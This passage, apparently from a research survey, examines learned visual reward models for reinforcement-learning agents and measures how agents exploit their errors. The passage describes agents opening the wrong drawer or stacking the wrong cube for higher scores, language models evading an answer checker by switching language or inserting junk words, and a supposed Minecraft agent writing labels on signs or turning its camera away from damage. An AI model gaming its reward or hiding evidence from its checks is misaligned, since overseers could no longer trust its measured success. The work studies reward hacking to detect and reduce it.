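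CLIP can also mistake an object's written name for the object. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2021 that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten "iPod" label on it. MineCLIP may have inherited this weakness along with CLIP's weights. If so, an agent that could write on Minecraft's signs might raise its score for "build a haunted house" by writing those words on a sign instead of building the house.

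Newer models can process a whole video and answer in words, but they still have trouble when a task goes backwards. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested robot reward models and general-purpose generative models on 2,792 recordings of 35 tasks. The paper includes examples in which the predicted value rises while a video plays in reverse. This failure resembles the one in the altered recordings, although the models and scores are of a different type.

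### Recordings of staged mistakes

Real mistakes look different from successes played backwards. A dropped cup falls, for example, whereas in a reversed recording it moves along the path of the robot's hand. For *RoboValue*, people therefore operated the robots by remote control and made mistakes on purpose. After the same initial mistake, the operator either carried on without correcting it, corrected it, or tried to correct it and failed.

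These recordings include both successful and failed corrections, and a model that rewards the corrective movement rather than its result will raise its score after both. Liu and colleagues found that even models that estimated progress well had difficulty recognising effective recovery. Some models also did well on forward progress but responded poorly when the robot lost progress.

Other recordings in the set show the same subtasks in a different order. If a task allows the robot to put away either the cup or the plate first, putting away the cup should earn about the same credit in either order. The models were often inconsistent here too. This inconsistency gives an agent an incentive to prefer one order for no good reason, which is harmless in this example but could slow down learning.

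*RoboValue* also changes the instruction while keeping the recording the same, as in the negation test. The new instruction specifies a different goal, so a model that only recognises competent robot movements will score the recording too high. Models trained to grade partial outcomes and individual steps did well at such fine distinctions. Better training labels can therefore fix some of the problems, though the same models may still fail to detect a recovery.

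### Grading complete attempts

In RoboRewardBench, a benchmark published with the RoboReward model, the model being tested gives a single grade from 1 to 5 at the end of each attempt. Its developers used it to compare 22 generative models. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, it has 2,831 test items. Five grades are more informative than a yes or no because they allow partial credit, for example when a robot puts away three of four cups. However, a grade at the end does not show whether a model would have given useful feedback during the attempt.

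Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to test both. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so most mistakes were ones that robots actually make. Annotators marked when the robot met each requirement of the task and when it lost progress. In one video, a robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, so the correct score falls to zero.

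The study compared 27 evaluators: 19 specialised robot reward models, seven general-purpose generative models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and one model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers. None used a plain CLIP matching score. The study lists RoboCLIP and the CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues among earlier methods but did not run them on the videos. The results therefore show which problems remain in newer models, but not how MineCLIP or CLIP would have performed.

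The best evaluators were good at judging finished attempts. For 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. This was true 85 percent of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75 percent for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model. TOPReward's figure was 38 percent, below the 44 percent for a random choice.

Final scores also helped select good recordings from a large collection. All attempts in Robometer's top tenth were complete successes, as were 93 percent of those in RoboReward's. In a random selection, 47 percent would have been complete successes.

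The models' results differed more on 34 failed attempts that looked like successes. In some, the robot made the right movement without its effect, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper. In others, it skilfully placed the wrong object or put an object in the wrong place. The researchers measured the share of these failures that scored at least as high as the median success at the same task. It was 3 percent for Flora-Rewarder and 9 percent for Robometer, but 56 percent for TOPReward and 72 percent for another specialised model, VLAC-8B. With only 34 attempts, a difference of two or three failures between models means little, but the gap between the best and the worst is large.

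### Scores during an attempt

Liang and colleagues tested step-by-step scores on each second in which the state of the task changed. The robot lost progress in 1,702 of these 17,381 steps. A model that always predicts progress would be right about 90 percent of the time, so it makes more sense to look at how well the models detected the losses.

The table gives precision, recall and F1 for the losses. The first column shows how closely the scores followed elapsed time in successful attempts. The general-purpose models saw the whole video and estimated the percentage of the task completed by each frame.

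| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

RoboReward detected almost as few losses as the clock. It was very good at selecting complete attempts, but it had only five grades, so its score stayed the same in about three quarters of the steps. VLAC-Cut had the best F1 score of the specialised single-camera models, yet it scored half of the 34 deceptive failures as high as a typical success. Developers therefore cannot choose a training reward only by how well it grades finished attempts.

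The median specialised model also gave false alarms, predicting a loss in a quarter of the steps in which the robot was making progress. If an agent's reward is the change in such a score, the agent will often receive a penalty for making progress. The general-purpose models gave few false alarms when given the whole video, but missed most of the real losses.

General-purpose models were also much better at detecting that a robot had dropped something than that it had put something in the wrong place. Given the whole video, they detected 12 to 39 percent of the losses that followed a drop or a failed release, but at most 6 percent of those that followed a wrong placement. A drop looks like a setback whatever the instruction is, while recognising a wrong placement requires comparing the destination with the instruction. The same difficulty arises for a Minecraft reward when an agent skilfully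 hunts a sheep after being told to hunt a cow.

Liang and colleagues compared how closely scores followed elapsed time and the state of the task in 131 attempts that included setbacks or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more with elapsed time than with the task state in most of these attempts. But the difference was small, with a median gap between the two correlations of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. The failures to detect wrong placements are stronger evidence that the scores depend on how an attempt looks.

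### When the camera misses the important part

Sometimes the available picture doesn't show enough for anyone to judge an attempt. A robot's arm may block the view, or a camera on its wrist may point away from the object it has just put down. Liang and colleagues tested 26 evaluators on views of the same attempt with and without the important evidence, and 24 did worse when it was hidden.

In 22 videos, the camera did not show the task at all, but no evaluator reported that the evidence was missing. The researchers gave the general-purpose models pairs of frames from these videos and asked whether the second frame was closer to the goal. Six of the seven models reported progress in 55 to 99 percent of the steps.

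The question was partly responsible, because it required an answer of +1 or −1 and did not allow "no change" or "cannot tell". When the same models saw the whole video and gave a percentage for each frame, their scores stayed nearly constant, which is about the best response possible without an option to abstain. The experiment shows that the tested set-ups have no way to report missing evidence, but it does not show that the models would be unable to recognise it if asked.

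Additional cameras helped some of the specialised models. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a model that accepts three views, improved when they received different views instead of three copies of the same view. They did better with a poor main view and two other views than with a single good view.

MineCLIP has only the agent's own view, and it cannot abstain either, because the probabilities of the goal and the negative prompts always add up to 1, even if the agent is looking at a blank wall. Under DIRECT, a task out of sight usually gets no reward, just like one the agent has not started. The Minecraft agent also controls where its camera points, which the robots cannot do with most of their cameras. An agent that damages a village while building a house could turn away from the damage, and a score based on the last 16 frames would no longer reflect it.

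## Controlled experiments with false rewards

A learned reward model can give a false positive, rewarding behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, or a false negative, failing to reward behaviour that does. Researchers can use recordings to measure how often a model makes each error, but they have to train agents to find out how the errors affect learning. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained agents for this purpose in *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the same study that tested altered recordings. They concluded that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. The 2023 paper behind one of their reward designs had instead attributed its failed training to false negatives, from a model that missed 11 percent of successes on average.

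### Three games and two reward designs

All three environments give an agent very little reward of their own. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys. Huang and colleagues wrote 97 instructions by hand to lead an agent through the rooms. For Minigrid, they generated 50 layouts of nine small rooms. The agent has to touch at least three objects in the right order and gets a reward of 1 only for completing the sequence. Crafter normally has no fixed goal, so they added a list of instructions that ends with mining a diamond.

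The agent works through the instructions one at a time. There are two reward designs: Pixl2R uses only the latest frame, and ELLM- uses a series of frames. In both, the agent receives the cosine similarity as an extra reward, up to a total of 2 per instruction in each episode. When the total reaches 2, the agent moves to the next instruction, even if it hasn't completed the current one. At a similarity of 0.4 per step, this would take five steps.

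The similarity came from CLIP or from X-CLIP, a related model trained on pairs of videos and texts. The researchers fine-tuned these models on annotated expert play, using 80,000 pairs each for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. The annotations described what the player was doing, so unlike MineCLIP, these models did not have to learn from off-topic chatter. Even so, X-CLIP's precision on test recordings was only 0.21 in Crafter and 0.17 in Minigrid, so about four in five of its rewards would have been false. CLIP was far more precise in both games, with about 0.7 in Minigrid, and the researchers therefore used it for the training experiments.

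### Worse than no learned reward

Agents trained with PPO for a million steps in Crafter and Minigrid and for eight million in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that takes about a billion to master. The score combines the success rates $s_k$ on the $N$ instructions:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt[N]{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_N)} - 1$$

This scoring favours broad competence. An agent that completes each of two instructions half the time scores 0.5, while one that always completes the first and never the second scores 0.41.

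For comparison, some agents received a novelty bonus called DEIR, which ignores the instructions. The table gives scores as fractions for Montezuma's Revenge and as percentages for the other two. The last column gives the average difference from DEIR.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Against novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
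| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

On their own, the learned rewards did worse than no added reward in all three games, though not always by much. The difference between 0.150 and 0.151 in Montezuma's Revenge is negligible, and ELLM-'s Minigrid score has a spread of 10 points, which is larger than the gap between that score and the 24.9 achieved with no added reward.

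The Minigrid agents with both rewards are the most convincing case. They scored 55.5 with the novelty bonus alone, so they could learn the task, and adding Pixl2R lowered their score to 17.3. The Crafter results are harder to attribute to errors in the reward. A Crafter player has to react to events, and the fixed list of instructions did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Huang and colleagues report that the list itself held the agents back, so even a perfect reward for following it might have lowered their scores.

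### Where the model paid

Montezuma's Revenge shows each room from a fixed camera, so the researchers could map where agents received the learned reward. The agent was supposed to fetch a key and leave, but it received the reward across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs.

Minigrid and Crafter have no such fixed view, so Huang and colleagues measured the number of steps between each reward and the agent reaching the goal state. They counted early rewards as false positives and late ones as false negatives. This count is strict, since it treats a reward that arrives one step early the same as one that arrives in the wrong room. Minigrid had many errors of both kinds, probably because its abstract shapes are very unlike CLIP's original training data.

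They describe the pattern on the map as reward hacking. The map does prove that the reward is misspecified, but an agent that is still learning falls off cliffs anyway, so a reward for falling does not show that the agent fell to get it.

### Removing true rewards and adding false ones

A learned reward model makes both false-positive and false-negative errors, so we cannot tell from its failures which kind is responsible. To separate them, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with an "oracle", a program that reads the game's internal state and detects exactly when the agent has reached a subgoal. They then corrupted the oracle's rewards in two ways. In the false-negative condition, they deleted the reward for x percent of the subgoal states. In the false-positive condition, the agent received every subgoal reward, plus a one-off reward of 0.1 at unrelated locations covering x percent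 of the map. The added rewards hurt the agents' performance more than the deletions did.

However, x percent of the subgoals and x percent of the map are very different amounts. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 each. At x = 10, the deletions remove one reward worth 1, while the additions create 100 false rewards worth 10 in total. The experiment therefore shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few missing true ones, but not that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

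This imbalance is partly realistic. An untrained agent fails almost all the time, so a reward model has far more chances to produce false positives than false negatives. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, a model that misclassifies 10 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures will miss one success and reward 99 failures.

A further experiment used more realistic errors. Agents had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and most of them also received a novelty bonus called RND. The researchers added one of three simulated rewards. The perfect reward was given only for reaching the right places in the right order. The imprecise reward was also given anywhere within a certain radius of the right place, so an agent could receive it while falling past a ledge. The third reward did not depend on the order of the instructions. The area under the learning curve is larger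 for agents that learn sooner.

| Reward added to PPO | Area under curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Perfect | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and imprecise | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and order-blind | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The order-blind reward did the most harm. Agents kept trying to carry out the last instruction, "walk left to the door", which is useless without the key. Completing every step would still have earned the most total reward, so the best policy had not changed. The agents never found it because they stayed near the starting point, where they could easily earn a reward. The imprecise reward led agents to visit dead ends more often, including the bottoms of cliffs.

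Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the novelty bonus as an extreme case of false negatives, in which every instruction reward is missing. This agent always succeeded, which supports their conclusion. But the first two rows of the same table show that, without a novelty bonus, agents always succeeded with the perfect reward and always failed with no reward, so false negatives are harmless only if something else can lead the agent to success.

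Agents also learned more slowly from the perfect reward alone than from the novelty bonus. The perfect reward encouraged agents to follow the written instructions, which send the player by way of a ladder and a conveyor belt, while the novelty-seeking agents discovered that they could jump straight to a rope.

### The pessimism argument

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the asymmetry. They build on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, a framework that Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan published in 2021. It treats the learned reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much true reward an agent can still earn from state $s$. The correct amount, assuming the best possible play, is $V^*(s)$. The estimate is called pessimistic if, in every state, some action justifies it:

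$$\max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big] \Big) \ge h(s)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward for the next step, and $\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$ is the average estimate for the state that follows. If an agent has just fallen off a cliff and can earn nothing more, every action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with an estimate of 0, so the left side is 0. The condition fails if the model gives the agent's current state an estimate of 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that the condition fails wherever $h$ is too high for one state and not too high for the states that follow it.

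The condition matters because of a bound on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best policy. Part of the shortfall arises because the agent has not yet mastered the task with the added reward. The rest, the bias, arises because the added reward makes it a different task. The bias is at most

$$(1-\beta)\,\gamma\,(B_1 + B_2)$$

where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the learned reward less weight the closer it is to 1. $B_1$ adds up how far $h$ falls below $V^*$ along the path of the best policy. $B_2$ adds up how far $h$ exceeds the best achievable value in the altered task, along the path that the agent actually takes. If $h$ is pessimistic, $B_2$ cannot be positive, and $B_1$ alone limits the bias. An overestimate removes this guarantee. It may also feed on itself, because the overestimated states attract the agent, which then spends more of its path in them.

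A looser bound allows a larger bias but does not prove slower learning. If the bound is 2 for one reward and 10 for another, the actual biases could still be 1.5 and 0.5. The bound also concerns the quality of a policy, not the number of training steps needed to reach it. Huang and colleagues describe false positives only as "potentially leading to slower convergence".

The argument has another gap, because false negatives can break the same condition. Suppose that grabbing a key leads to a true reward of 1 on the next step, and that the agent is one step before the key. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct values are 1 for holding the key and 0.9 for standing before it. If the model estimates the earlier state correctly but gives holding the key a value of 0, the left side of the condition for the earlier state is 0, which is less than its estimate of 0.9. So $h$ is no longer pessimistic, even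 though no estimate is too high. The theory therefore favours consistently cautious estimates, which a model that misses some successes does not produce.

### Other tests of the asymmetry

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, had already compared the two errors on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. With some probability, they changed positive rewards to negative (false negatives) or negative rewards to positive (false positives). The arm still learned when the rate of false negatives was very high, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. Their explanation is that a false positive encourages the agent to return to the wrong place, while an agent that misses one reward for success can still earn another.

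That explanation fits a model that always makes the same mistake better than it fits their experiment. If chance decides each flip separately, no wrong place is better than any other. Let the correct rewards be $R_+$ and $R_-$. With false positives at rate $p$, the average advantage of being at the goal is

$$R_+ - \big(p R_+ + (1-p) R_-\big) = (1-p)(R_+ - R_-)$$

and false negatives at rate $p$ reduce it by exactly the same factor. The goal remains the best place to be in both cases. The difference more likely comes from how often the errors occur, since an arm that is still learning spends most of its time away from the goal, where every step can produce a false positive.

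Two 2026 studies of language models further complicate these findings. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks and randomly corrupted the verdicts on its code. The table gives the peak test scores for some of the combinations.

| False negatives | False positives | Peak score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.892 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.896 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.878 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.860 |
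| 15% | 50% | 0.886 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.781 |

False positives were slightly worse than false negatives when the rate of the other error was 5 percent, but false negatives were slightly worse when it was 15 percent. The paper concludes that such differences do not establish a general preference for either kind of error. Each combination was run essentially once, and even effectively random verdicts gave a peak of 0.781, so the tasks left little room to see the effect of either error.

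Systematic errors affect training differently from random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which the program that checked a language model's answers rejected every answer in English, correct or not. At first, nearly all correct answers went unrewarded. Then one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector fail. After that, both could improve at the task, so the false negatives had only delayed training. If the checker had instead rejected every answer on a particular subject, the models would have had no way around it and could not have learned that subject.

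Jiang and Lu used a focal reward that Minecraft agents earned by approaching and facing a cow, which does not fulfil the instruction to hunt one. These rewards were false positives by the definition above, but they helped agents learn to hunt by leading them to where they could earn the large reward for success. The novelty bonuses in Huang and colleagues' experiments also reward behaviour that completes no part of the task, but they stop once a place becomes familiar. A false reward does lasting harm when an agent can keep earning it without getting closer to completing the task. Huang and colleagues partly accept this, writing that their tasks, chosen for extremely sparse rewards, may exaggerate the damage from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help an agent explore.

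### BiMI

Their remedy is a reward called BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), which pays less often and distrusts instructions that seem too easy to fulfil. For each instruction,

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{p \ge \hat{q}\} - f,\; 0\big)$$

where $p$ is the model's matching score and $\hat{q}$ is a threshold. The bracketed term is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The frequency $f$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the model judged this instruction fulfilled. The agent receives the reward once and then moves on to the next instruction.

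Suppose the model accepted "climb the ladder" at 60 percent of all steps in the last round, including many when the agent was nowhere near a ladder. The agent now gets a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for it. If the model accepted "grab the key" at only 2 percent of steps, the agent gets 0.98 for that. Under the original designs, the agent could have received up to 2 for either.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold using correct pairs of recordings and instructions, aiming for at least 90 percent of them to pass. This limits false negatives on the recordings but does not limit how many wrong behaviours also pass, so the protection against false positives comes mainly from the one-time reward and the subtraction. A strict enough threshold can reduce false positives. In *VLAW* (2026), a generative model judged robot attempts and accepted too many failed ones when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting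 an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the false positives in a hand-labelled sample of 40 attempts.

The table compares the original rewards with BiMI and with a version that has the single payment but not the subtraction.

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, original | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
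| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, original | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, single payment | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid, and most of that gain came from giving the reward only once. The agents did better than those with no added reward (24.9) but worse than those with only the novelty bonus (55.5). Combining BiMI with the novelty bonus gave no clear improvement over the bonus alone in Minigrid. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination did much better than either part, scoring 0.267 and 0.279 with the two designs, against 0.174 for novelty alone, and agents received very little reward for falling off cliffs.

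In Crafter, BiMI made both designs worse. Players must drink, eat and sleep repeatedly to survive, so the model should recognise these activities often, but the subtraction treats frequent successes like frequent mistakes. No version came close to the 16.8 that agents scored without instructions.

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 44.5 percent over the original rewards, nearly all of it from Minigrid. Across the other two games, BiMI's average effect without the novelty bonus is slightly negative.

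### FuRL

BiMI changes how the model's scores are converted into rewards, while Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, correct the scores themselves during training. They call the raw scores "fuzzy", meaning roughly right about the task but wrong about details that decide success. In one example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to open a door. The agent moved the gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle, and got stuck there.

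The agent receives a reward of 1 for success, plus the matching score multiplied by 0.05. The score comes from the contrastive model LIV. Fu and colleagues leave LIV itself unchanged but pass its image and text embeddings through two small networks, which they train on the agent's own attempts. For an image $o_p$ from a successful attempt and an image $o_n$ from a failed one, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; r(o_n) - r(o_p) + \delta\big)$$

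where $r$ is the corrected score and $\delta$ is a margin. With a margin of 0.1, a failed image at 0.30 and a successful one at 0.25 give a loss of 0.15, and the loss disappears once the successful image leads by 0.1. The same formula teaches the networks to score later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones.

This correction needs at least one success, which an agent stuck beside a door never achieves. Fu and colleagues therefore let a second agent, trained on the success reward alone, take turns controlling the arm within each episode. The second agent can move the arm away from a position with a high fuzzy score, and both agents learn from the shared experience. Until the first success, the small networks learn to give higher scores to images that resemble a picture of the finished task.

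The table shows average success rates on ten Meta-World tasks after a million steps, with five runs per task.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Matching score only | 0% |
| Success reward only | 37% |
| Success reward and raw LIV score | 28% |
| The same, with a second agent | 54% |
| FuRL without a goal picture | 70% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding the raw LIV score lowered the average by nine points. On the button-pressing task, no run succeeded with the raw score, but all five did with the full method, FuRL. The second agent accounts for more than half of FuRL's improvement over the raw score, so escaping from false rewards mattered at least as much as correcting them. FuRL also worked with CLIP, raising the average from 38 percent with the raw score to 70 percent. Unlike LIV's raw score, CLIP's did not lower the average.

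The pretrained model accounted for only part of the gain. Fu and colleagues trained agents without its embeddings, and these did worse than FuRL but better than agents trained with the success reward alone. Much of the useful information came from the success signal, which sorted the images that the networks learned to rank.

FuRL depends on that success signal. Every method scored zero on peg insertion and on pick-and-place, two multi-stage tasks in which an agent rarely succeeds by chance. Minecraft doesn't signal when an agent has built a house, so a person would have to label the successful attempts before FuRL could begin its correction.

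## Agents observed exploiting a learned visual reward

To show that an agent has exploited a learned reward, researchers need to track both the reward and the true outcome during training. The reports of Minecraft agents staring at their target and of rewards for falling off cliffs give only part of this evidence. Baumli and colleagues found no exploitation of their CLIP reward. Two studies from 2026 tracked both. In some of their experiments, the agent earned more reward without ever succeeding, and in others it did the wrong task more often. Most of the reward models in these studies were generative, but one group of experiments used a contrastive score.

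### Rising reward without success

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on Assemble-Nut, a Meta-World task in which the arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative vision-language model. At every step, the model received the task description and frames from the episode so far, and classified the task as complete (1) or incomplete (0). Over five training runs, the average reward rose, but the simulator's own check never registered a success.

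The model's errors on recorded demonstrations help explain this. Gumbsch and colleagues cut each successful demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning but end at successive steps, so some show unfinished attempts and others finished ones. In Assemble-Nut, the model rewarded 5.3 percent of the unfinished clips but only 0.6 percent of the finished ones. That false positive rate was lower than the 26.1 percent on a task with a can, but an unfinished attempt was still about nine times as likely to earn the reward as a finished one, so an agent stood to lose reward by placing the nut.

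### Choosing a prompt from demonstrations

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the reward model unchanged and searches for a better prompt before the agent starts training:

1. A second vision-language model receives the current prompt, a labelled demonstration, the error rates and some wrongly judged clips, and writes a new prompt.
2. The reward model judges the clips again with the new prompt.
3. The new prompt replaces the old one if it improves the objective below.
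4. The search repeats this for 100 steps. After ten separate searches, the best prompt becomes the fixed prompt for training.

$$\text{objective} = \text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Rejecting an additional 1% of the unfinished clips counts as much as going from accepting no finished clips to accepting all of them, so the search mainly selects prompts that avoid false positives. For Assemble-Nut, the chosen prompt describes the nut as a grey circular object and requires it to rest fully on the peg in the final frame. The table shows the percentage of clips that earned a reward before and after the search.

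| Task | Unfinished clips | Finished clips |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3 → 0 | 0.6 → 14.9 |
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1 → 0 | 100 → 68.8 |
| Stick-Pull | 0 → 0 | 0 → 41.3 |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4 → 0 | 33.3 → 6.7 |

The zeros are probably too optimistic. The search tried up to 1,000 prompts on clips from only three demonstrations per task and kept the one that did best on those same clips. All the unfinished clips came from attempts that went on to succeed, so none show the kinds of failure an agent might produce. Some prompts rely on incidental details of the demonstrations. One for closing a box also requires the box to be off the table, which is not part of the task.

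Agents still learned more with the chosen prompts. In Meta-World, their success rates were up to 40 percent higher than with the original prompts. On NutAssembly-Square, a task from another benchmark, the chosen prompt produced better agents although it missed 93 percent of the finished clips. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the chosen prompt raised the success rate by 20 percent after about 100 episodes. All of these agents received a single reward at the end of each episode. The Assemble-Nut agent that never succeeded received a reward at every step, which gave it many more chances to collect false positives.

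### Opening the wrong drawer

An agent can also exploit a reward while it gets better at the task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. After the policy had learned from demonstrations, they trained it further, using as its reward the success probability that Robometer, the generative reward model described earlier, gave at the end of each attempt.

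The simulator measured how far each drawer moved. An attempt succeeded if the policy opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the policy missed that target and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

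| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer increased both outcomes. Luo and colleagues also saw the effect when they ran the trained policies on a real robot, with 120 attempts per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0 percent after training on true completion.

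This problem would not have shown up as a fall in true reward, which Baumli and colleagues looked for, because success was rising. Testing Robometer's accuracy on recordings would not have revealed it either. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot had hardly done anything. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time.

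Robometer mostly failed to distinguish which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). When they changed it to "pick up the cup", all scores dropped to almost zero.

### The selection effect

Luo and colleagues explain these results with a formula for an idealised form of training, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy. The best policy then carries out each behaviour $\tau$ with probability

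$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the behaviour's initial probability, $r(\tau)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average over all attempts. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.32 over all attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, so both should become more frequent.

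Suppose an untrained agent makes 1,000 attempts. The reward model gives 0.8 to the 100 successes and 0.2 to 891 of the failures, but it gives 0.9 to the other nine. This model would do very well in a test on recordings, since a random success outscores a random failure 99 percent of the time. The formula gives the following results as optimisation gets stronger.

| Strength, 1/β | Average score | Successes | Overrated failures | Other failures |
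|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.88 | 17% | 83% | 0% |

At first, successes and overrated failures both replace ordinary failures. Once few ordinary failures remain, the average score can rise further only if overrated failures replace successes.

This can happen even if the model overrates attempts no more often than it underrates them. If it scores half of a group of equally bad attempts 0.1 too high and the other half 0.1 too low, its average error is zero, but the top-scoring attempts are all overrated. The same kind of selection appears in Luo and colleagues' second drawer study, which started from a different policy. They collected 20,992 attempts from policies at various stages of training. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17 percent of these attempts but 13 of the 16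 that Robometer scored highest.

Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation also pushes a policy towards behaviour that the reward model's training data barely cover, where its scores are least reliable. The selection effect does not require new behaviour, because it can make the agent's existing mistakes more frequent.

Luo and colleagues' figures roughly show how much each cause contributed. They used the formula to reweight the initial policy's attempts, and reweighting cannot create new behaviour. It predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-drawer failures, while the measured increase over eight training runs was 10.2 points. In the second study, the predicted increase was 3.9 points and the measured increase was 3.8. Most of the exploitation therefore came from a mistake that was already visible before training.

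### When success falls, including with a contrastive score

In other experiments, Luo and colleagues let the agent choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns, which the policy turns into movements. With so few options, the agent can concentrate on the highest-scoring patterns. They trained some of these agents with Robometer on the drawer task and others with LIV, a contrastive model, on stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block with a blue cube nearby. LIV's reward was based on the cosine similarity between the final image and the instruction. The table pools five drawer runs and four stacking runs.

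| Outcome | Before training | Trained on the learned reward | Trained on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer with Robometer, success | 19% | 7% | 77% |
| Drawer with Robometer, wrong drawer | 18% | 83% | 4% |
| Stacking with LIV, success | 32% | 6% | 88% |
| Stacking with LIV, wrong cube | 28% | 69% | 7% |

In the stacking runs, LIV's similarity rose from about −0.170 to −0.163 while the agents learned to stack the blue cube. For agents trained on the true outcome, which mostly stacked the red cube, it fell to about −0.177. The contrastive score therefore gave the agents an incentive to stack the wrong cube.

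These runs come from the two combinations of task and reward in which every run went wrong. Of the 29 combinations of training run and distracting cube, 11 showed a clear increase in wrong-object failures. LIV produced no clear increase when the second cube was almost the same red as the target, or in any of its six drawer runs.

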